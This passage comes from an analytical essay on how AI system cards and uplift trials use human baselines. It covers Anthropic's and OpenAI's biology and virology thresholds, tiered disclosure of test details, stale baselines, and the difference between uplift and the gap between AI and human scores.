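The most serious gap is that the card doesn't say what resources participants could use. Dyno began testing people more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so if later participants could use chatbots, the 57 scores combine results from people working alone and people using AI. This omission alone means the card fails STREAM's minimum requirement for testing conditions.

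Recruitment matters too. Anthropic calls the participants "candidates" at one point, which suggests some were applying for jobs. If so, they were probably highly motivated, but the sample would leave out experts who weren't looking for work.

#### What the RNA results can support

Claude Opus 5 attempted the short RNA task eight times, and its average score was above the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants for both prediction and design. Its rank in the wider job market is harder to determine. Even if the participants were a random sample, the score at their 75th percentile could lie anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of all such people.

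Anthropic summarises the result as "matching top US labor-market performers". That is fair if "top" means the top quarter, but about 14 of the 57 people scored above the threshold. The second threshold was the best person's score, and Anthropic doesn't report that the model's average beat it. One of the eight attempts beat the best person at predicting the scores of the most successful sequences. But Anthropic added that measure later, after finding it better at separating recent models, and one good attempt doesn't show that the model can do this reliably.

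Anthropic also tested several versions of the model and reports the highest score for each evaluation. This makes sense when a company is checking whether a model is dangerous, but the version it released might score somewhat lower.

The baseline can't settle whether the model could replace one of a few "world-leading specialists" in a biological weapons programme, which is the question that matters most to Anthropic. The 57 participants may not include anyone at that level, and a task of two or three hours covers only a small part of such work. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator.

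One of Anthropic's reasons for concluding that Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold was that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, seemed stronger. In a small trial, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested protein designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none. This is evidence about which model is more capable, but it doesn't compare either model with a specialist. McCaslin and colleagues' warning about ratcheting also applies to this kind of comparison.

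A second Dyno test in the card has no human baseline. Models had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic says no human results are available but doesn't explain why. It instead compares the models with a simple application of ESM-2, an AI model trained on protein sequences. Opus 5 did better than this reference using reasoning alone, but readers can't tell whether a virologist would have beaten both.

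#### Two companies, one group of virologists

Even a well-documented baseline can lead to different conclusions if companies compare models with different statistics from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a virology test from SecureBio on which 36 experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats that average as its threshold for a notable result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses 31%, the estimated 80th percentile of the experts' scores. A model that scored 25% would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The latest models exceed both thresholds, with Opus 5 scoring 59% and GPT-6 Astra 56%.

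Another test in OpenAI's card shows how much scoring can affect a result. It has 60 questions about practical knowledge of laboratory work, and OpenAI's threshold is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used as the group's answer. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. About 16 of the 54 questions counted as correct were ones Astra hadn't fully answered. OpenAI reasonably counts refusals this way to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. The 90% is a reason for caution, but it isn't proof that Astra knows more than the experts.

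### Secrecy and tiered disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous could help an attacker, and publishing the questions could let future models learn the answers. Companies may also want to protect their testing methods from competitors.

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies in their interviews. Because of security or commercial concerns, the interviewees did not expect three of the studies to be published. Human baselines in the same fields face similar constraints, which can bias the public record, especially if companies are more willing to publish reassuring findings than alarming ones.

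Most of the details STREAM asks for about human participants are safe to publish, though. Knowing that 19 scientists took a test, had eight hours and earned $200 an hour doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and it reveals little about how a company built its model. A company that withholds such facts on security grounds should have to explain the risk. Some other details are riskier to publish, such as a breakdown of scores showing which steps in making a weapon people find hardest.

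For details that really are sensitive, STREAM lets a company leave them out without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. A fuller system of tiered access could have three levels:

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Participants, recruitment, overall scores with uncertainty, time, resources, pay and a redacted example question |
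| Vetted researchers | Scores for individual people and questions, instructions and grading rules, without dangerous content |
| An independent body with security clearance | All questions, answers and records of the study |

The public still has to trust the independent body, so the body should state specifically what it checked. People can hold the body to a claim such as "We confirmed that 36 virologists worked without AI and that the company graded them by the same rules as the model." "We reviewed the baseline" is too vague, because it could mean that someone spent an hour reading a summary. The company should also disclose whether it chose or paid the reviewers.

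### When an old baseline goes stale

Testing experts is expensive, so companies reuse old results. This is reasonable if the AI system takes the same test and similar people, tested today under the conditions named in the claim, would probably get about the same score.

Changes in tools are the most common reason for doubt. Software for analysing biological sequences has improved greatly since 2018, so a recent participant in Dyno's test may have had an advantage over an early one even without a chatbot. Dyno could check this by comparing scores across years. If people tested in 2019 and 2025 did about equally well, combining their scores would be defensible. If the later group did much better, Anthropic should compare its model with that group separately, and Dyno should say what tools the group had.

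People's skills change too. If programmers get out of practice at working without AI, an old baseline will overstate how well today's programmers do unaided. A company can still use the old baseline as a sound record of how programmers performed at the time, as long as it gives the date.

New questions or formats usually require a new baseline. OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures into open-ended ones, which are harder. It then tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience on the new version. Their 80th percentile score was 54%, above Astra's 41%. Scores from the multiple-choice version would have been the wrong comparison, because people could have guessed some of those answers.

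Smaller changes may not require collecting new human answers. If a team corrects its answer key, it can regrade the old answers, provided it saved them. But if the questions leak, the team needs new questions and people to answer them.

#### The boiling frog

Researchers who regularly update the baseline may miss a large change that happens in small steps, because they always compare a new AI system with people who use the latest tools. This "boiling frog" concern came up in interviews by Paskov and colleagues.

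Suppose biologists score 40% without AI and a new system scores 50%. A year later, biologists using that system score 50% and its successor scores 60%. The year after, biologists using the successor score 60% and the next system scores 70%. Each system leads that year's biologists by 10 points, so a company that promised extra precautions at a 20-point lead would never take them. Measured against the original 40%, the lead has grown from 10 points to 30.

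The company can avoid this by keeping the original baseline and adding a current one. The original shows how much AI has improved, and the current one shows how much better the newest system is than people with today's tools. The company should specify which baseline a threshold refers to, since otherwise it could switch to whichever one lets it avoid acting.

### Questions for a claim of superhuman performance

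OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Readers can practise on this claim with the questions below, which apply to any claim of this kind. If nobody can answer the first two, the others hardly matter.

1. Who were the people, and how many took the test? ARC-AGI-3's baseline is the median player on each level, so "human" here means an ordinary player.
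2. How much time did they have, and what could they use? If they used AI, theirs isn't a human-only score.
3. Did the AI system take the same test under comparable conditions? ARC Prize measured Astra's overall score as 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with its standard software. A reader should find out which one the 96% came from.
4. Which human score did the system beat? Beating the median player on nearly every level doesn't show that it can beat the best players.
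5. Is the lead larger than the uncertainty in both scores, including the uncertainty from the choice of questions?
6. When did people take the test, and have their tools, their skills or the questions changed since then?
7. Does the claim go beyond what the test measured? Kamradt limited his to "the benchmark", so a headline about human-level intelligence would need much more evidence.

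## Why uplift research leaves out human baselines

Much of the advice that Paskov and colleagues collected from uplift researchers also applies to human baselines, such as how to stop participants from using a chatbot. The study put human baselines out of scope, which was sensible for a set of interviews about uplift trials. But researchers who run such trials still need to know how well the AI system does by itself and how well an expert does.

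### What the RAND interview study excluded

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) first published the study in March as a RAND working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and a revised version followed in May. RAND approves its working papers for circulation, but they may not have gone through peer review.

The team interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Fourteen worked for American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The practitioners discussed 16 uplift studies, which had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. Six of the studies were about biology.

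To find people to interview, the team first did a quick literature review. It searched Google Scholar for articles from January 2023 to June 2025 that contained either "human uplift" or "randomized controlled trial", along with a phrase such as "access to ChatGPT". Of the 106 articles it found, 10 met the team's criteria. The team approached those ten articles' authors, added researchers from AI companies and others whom two senior members of the team knew about, and asked each interviewee to suggest more people. It interviewed only people who had worked on a study that met the same criteria.

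The RAND team included only experiments that compared how people performed with and without access to a language model. They excluded comparisons between people alone and AI alone "because they are not interactive". They also noted that guidelines for human baselines already exist, citing the checklist by Kevin Wei and colleagues. Wei is also the second author of the RAND study, so the exclusion is unlikely to reflect a low opinion of baselines.

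A separate rule excluded experiments that gave people only static outputs, meaning text the system had produced beforehand. The stated reason is that direct interaction creates "important causal pathways and threat vectors" that static outputs lack. For example, a biologist with a printout of an AI system's advice can't tell the system that the advice failed and ask what to try next.

The paper gives no further reasons for leaving out baselines, so any fuller explanation has to be inferred. The team wanted to collect the problems that arise when people use AI in an experiment. Some participants are much better at prompting a model, the model may change during the study, and people who know they have AI may behave differently because of what they expect from it. None of these problems affects a biologist working without AI. The team may also have wanted to keep the review manageable, since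 a search for "randomized controlled trial" and "LLM" returned close to 4,000 results.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reaches the same boundary through a definition. It defines an AI evaluation trial as a randomised controlled trial "measuring the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome". It contrasts such trials with benchmark evaluations. It also suggests that researchers state their findings in a standard form: in a given population and task, assignment to AI access caused a certain change in a human outcome, compared with a stated alternative. The claim that a model outscored biologists by 40 points doesn't fit this form, because it doesn't describe the effect of giving anyone access to anything. (STREAM, the reporting standard, does the reverse and covers baselines but not these trials.)

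These rules determine which studies belong in a document and don't require researchers to leave anything out of a trial. A study that compared people with and without AI, and also scored the AI system alone, would have met the RAND team's criterion.

### Why one result can't replace the other

Let H be the average score of people alone, W their score with the AI system, and A the score of the system alone. Then

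uplift = W − H

baseline gap = A − H

In the invented biology test, people alone score 40 and the AI system alone scores 80, so the baseline gap is 40 points. Uplift could still be small or large, because it depends on how people score when they use the system (W), which the baseline gap leaves out. Uplift can also be calculated without the system's own score (A).

| Users | People alone (H) | People with AI (W) | AI alone (A) | Uplift | Baseline gap |
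|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ignore the system | 40 | 45 | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| Use it and catch its mistakes | 40 | 85 | 80 | 45 | 40 |

An uplift of 5 would result if people accepted the system's answer on one question in eight, chosen at random, and relied on themselves for the rest:

40 + (1/8) × (80 − 40) = 45

People who accepted every answer would score 80. To reach 85, they would have to keep some of their own answers, and choose well. If their mistakes had nothing to do with the system's mistakes, at least one of the two would be right on

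1 − (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.88

or 88% of questions. On 56% of questions, exactly one of them would be right, and people would have to pick the right answer in about 95% of those cases to score 85. An uplift of 45 is therefore possible but would take unusually good judgement.

Uplift can also be negative, as it was for the software developers in METR's first experiment, who took longer with AI. So the RAND team was right to treat uplift studies and human baselines as different. A system can far outperform people on a task and still give its users little or no help.

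Subtracting uplift from the baseline gap gives

(A − H) − (W − H) = A − W

The shortfall is how much better the system does alone than people do with it. It is 35 points for users who mostly ignore the system and −5 for those who catch its mistakes. A trial can't measure the shortfall unless it also scores the system alone.

### A trial in which the models often did better alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured all three scores. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and they worked on computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons. Some used several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet, without AI search summaries. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

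The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. But it labels the confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds ratio, which isn't the same as a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, which agrees with the paper's figure of over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect.

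This result alone doesn't show that the novices used the models well. On two of the four tests below, the models' scores without the novices suggest that the novices did not.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 23.9 |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | −0.2 |
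| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −6.7 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on the multiple-choice questions with a plain prompt and no worked examples, so the models' scores are roughly what a participant would get by pasting in the questions and copying the answers. On the molecular biology test, a participant who did this with a good model would probably have scored far higher than the novices did.

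Participants' notes suggest why they didn't. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They also cite earlier research, including a 2024 paper by Vaccaro and others, as evidence that novices can rely too little on a model that outperforms them. But deferring may not have caused the higher scores, because people may defer more on easy questions, where the models agree with each other and are usually right.

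The result for Humanity's Last Exam shows that people using a model can score higher than the model does alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended tasks. But participants could also search the web, and a few found the exam's questions posted online in full, so the team stopped collecting data on that test early. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from those searches.

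One task produced no uplift. On a long virology problem, novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team had given everyone, including the control group, the scientific paper describing the method they needed, which probably removed most of the work a model could have helped with. Uplift depends on what the control group has.

Only ten of the 57 participants, all without a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tests, which include all four in the table. The other 47 did coding tasks and the long virology problem. Most participants in the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Members of the public, or people with a strong motive, might have used the models quite differently.

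### A laboratory trial without an AI-only score

The best evidence for testing people and AI together comes from a trial with a disappointing result, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They had to work out without instruction how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus.

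Four of the 77 people with models completed all three of these tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

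More detailed measures favoured the group with models. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

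Language models had already outperformed experts on written virology questions, so anyone who had seen only benchmark scores would probably have expected a larger benefit than the study found. A group of biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the three tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Comparing written answers could not have shown how much of that advantage would disappear in the laboratory, which supports the RAND team's emphasis on interaction.

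But the trial can't show why it disappeared. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The benchmarks may not test skills that laboratory work requires, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Alternatively, participants may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for analysis. The team notes that both explanations could be true and calls separating them a key challenge for future studies.

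An AI-only score could help with part of this. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 and order suitable chemicals, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. A team could give the models the same problem directly, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt written by a molecular biologist. If the models failed both times, the participants could hardly have got the right answer from them. If the models succeeded only with the biologist's prompt, the novices' prompting would be a likely cause of the models' errors. Testing whether a model could teach someone to handle a pipette would still require a trial with people.

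The trial also had no expert group, which makes the 5% and 7% hard to interpret. If 95% of trained molecular biologists could finish the same tasks in 39 sessions, the novices were far below expert level. If only 20% could, the schedule or the success criteria were severe, and the low rates are weaker evidence about the novices' ability. That could well be the case, since Hong and colleagues report that the tasks were considerably harder than they had expected from pilot tests and expert advice.

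### What baselines add to an uplift trial

#### How far people were lifted

Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study took the virology test whose expert scores Anthropic and OpenAI use as thresholds. They scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, more than a fivefold increase. Experts scored 22.2%, so the novices with models outscored them, even though 27.7% would be a low mark on most exams. If experts had scored 90%, the same uplift would have left the novices far below the experts' score.

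A team can express this as the share of the gap between novices and experts that AI access closes:

(27.7 − 5.1) / (22.2 − 5.1) = 1.3

A value of 1 means that novices with AI match experts. Here, the novices' gain from AI was about 30% larger than the gap between novices and experts. The ratio needs a reliable expert score and a clear gap between the two groups. If experts had scored only 7%, the same uplift would have given a ratio of about 12, which would mainly show that the questions were too hard for everyone.

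Experts and novices should also work under the same conditions. The experts in Zhang et al. had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. If novices had longer on the same questions, part of their lead over the experts could come from the extra time.

#### What users left unused

On the molecular biology test, the novices with models scored 25.3%, the experts 32.5%, and the models alone 49.2%. The first two scores show that AI hadn't brought the novices up to expert level. But the models alone scored about 17 points higher than the experts, so the novices could have outscored the experts just by using the models better.

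This matters for forecasts, because an uplift trial with today's users measures only how well people perform with AI now, not how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had become much better at using it. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse the two. A model's own score gives a rough idea of how much room there is for improvement, at least on tasks the model can do from start to finish.

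The shortfall also helps a team decide how to respond to a disappointing result. If people gain 5 points from a system that scores 80 alone, it makes sense to improve the training or the interface. If the system scores only 42 alone, the team probably needs a better one.

#### Systems without a user

Some AI agents can finish a task without anyone's help. If an agent finds and fixes a software bug, W has no obvious meaning, because nobody used the agent to do their own work. The useful comparison is with a programmer who fixes the same bug, which requires a human baseline. Researchers could still run an uplift trial on the people who assign and check the agent's work, but the trial would measure how well those people manage the agent.

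*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that as AI systems become more autonomous, how people work with them may change in ways its framework can't fully account for. Uplift trials will remain important where a person has to do part of the task, as in a laboratory. For work that a system can do alone, the difference it makes to a user will matter less.

#### What these additions cost

Scoring the AI system alone on computer tasks is cheap because it needs no participants. For example, Zhang and colleagues' baseline for the long virology problem took ten runs on each of four models. Expert scores can be expensive, and for physical work an AI-only score may be impossible or may cover only the planning. These are good reasons to leave out a particular measurement, but they vary from trial to trial, so they don't justify a general rule.

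### Why static-output studies are still useful

The RAND team also excludes experiments in which researchers give people an AI system's prepared answers. These experiments can help explain why a person does badly with a good AI system. The person may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. People given prepared answers don't have to ask questions, so if they still do badly, the cause is how they judge and use the answers.

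Suppose the biology team adds a group of biologists who see the AI system's answer to each question but can't talk to the system.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Biologists alone | 40% |
| Biologists who talk to the AI system | 55% |
| Biologists who see its prepared answers | 70% |
| AI system alone | 80% |

The shortfall is 80 − 55 = 25 points. Ten of those points (80 − 70) remain even when people are shown the answers, so they come from rejecting good advice. The other 15 (70 − 55) arise when people have to get the answers themselves. The team should therefore expect more from teaching people to prompt than from telling them to trust the system.

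This split is only approximate, because a conversation can also help people by letting them challenge a mistake or ask for an explanation, which a prepared answer doesn't allow. If that adds 5 points, poor questions actually lower scores by 20 points, and the two effects partly cancel out. For the same reason, a static-output study can't replace an uplift trial, particularly on long tasks. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and no set of prepared answers could have covered them all.

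### How to measure all three

The simplest design starts with an ordinary uplift trial. The biology team randomly assigns biologists to work with or without the AI system, then runs the system by itself on the same questions. Graders mark all the answers together, without knowing who or what produced them. If the claim involves experts, a group of them takes the test as well.

The comparison with the system alone depends on matching the questions and conditions, as in any human baseline. The team should use the same version of the system throughout, since an update during the trial would mean that some participants had used a different version from the one tested alone.

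If participants can choose among several models, the team also has to decide which score to use for "AI alone". On Humanity's Last Exam, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 10.7%, and the best scored 21.1%. The best score suits a claim about what was available to participants, though they didn't know in advance which model would be best. An average weighted by how often participants used each model would better describe the help they had.

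A team with few participants can have each person work under both conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this with their ten non-scientists, who alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them. Each person is compared with themselves, which removes differences in general ability. But people may learn something from a model on one task and use it on the next, when they are supposed to be working without AI.

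#### Judges, an algorithm and cash bail

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical method for comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone in a single study. Researchers randomise whether the decision-maker receives an AI recommendation in each case, so the same person can contribute to both human conditions. They score the AI alone by treating its recommendations as the final decisions.

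They applied the method to their own trial of a pretrial risk assessment, a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In some cases, a judge received the tool's recommendation before deciding whether to impose cash bail, which requires a defendant to put up money to be released.

Such decisions are harder to score than biology questions because they have no answer key. If a judge imposes bail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 cases, and releasing a defendant without bail counts as correct if the defendant returns to court.

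| | Released without bail | Returned to court | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Judge with recommendation | 720 | 570 | 150 |

Let N be the number of defendants in each group who would have returned without bail. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge imposed unnecessary bail on N − 560 of them when deciding alone and N − 570 when given the recommendation. The recommendation therefore prevented 10 cases of unnecessary bail, whatever N is. It also led the judge to release 10 more people who failed to return, so the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

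The algorithm alone is harder to score because it might have released some defendants on whom the judge imposed bail, and nobody observed what those defendants would have done without bail. Unless researchers make further assumptions, they can generally estimate only a range for the algorithm's error rate. Teams that use questions with known answers avoid this problem.

In the real trial, the recommendations didn't improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a language model made decisions less accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could test the language model even though it wasn't part of the trial, because their method can evaluate any rule for deciding the same cases.

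The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, so there was less to gain from following it more closely. Without this AI-only result, the lack of uplift might suggest that the judge had ignored good advice. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, the models did much better than their users, so there was more to gain from following them. A team that knew only that the uplift was small in both cases could not tell these situations apart.

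The bail trial would not have met the RAND team's criteria, because the judge's tool wasn't a language model and the judge received a recommendation from it but could not converse with it.

### How common the exclusion is

The RAND review is weak evidence about uplift research in general. Paskov and colleagues call its results only "broadly suggestive" of wider practice. Their search required phrases about access to AI, which papers on human baselines have little reason to contain, so it would have missed many baseline studies before the team applied its exclusion. They don't report how many of the 96 rejected articles were baseline studies, or how many of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews also scored the AI system alone.

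The trials described here differ from one another in what they measured.

| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Separate expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | On four of eight benchmarks |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the judge was already a professional |

Three studies are too few to show how often researchers leave baselines out, especially since two of them are useful examples because they included an AI-only score. The advice to researchers also varies. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend measuring all three scores in every study of harmful uplift.

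Finding out would require counting how many uplift trials in a broader sample report an AI-only score and how many report an expert score. The count should separate trials that could not have had an AI-only score, such as those that depend on laboratory skills, from trials where the team could have run the model on the same questions in an afternoon.
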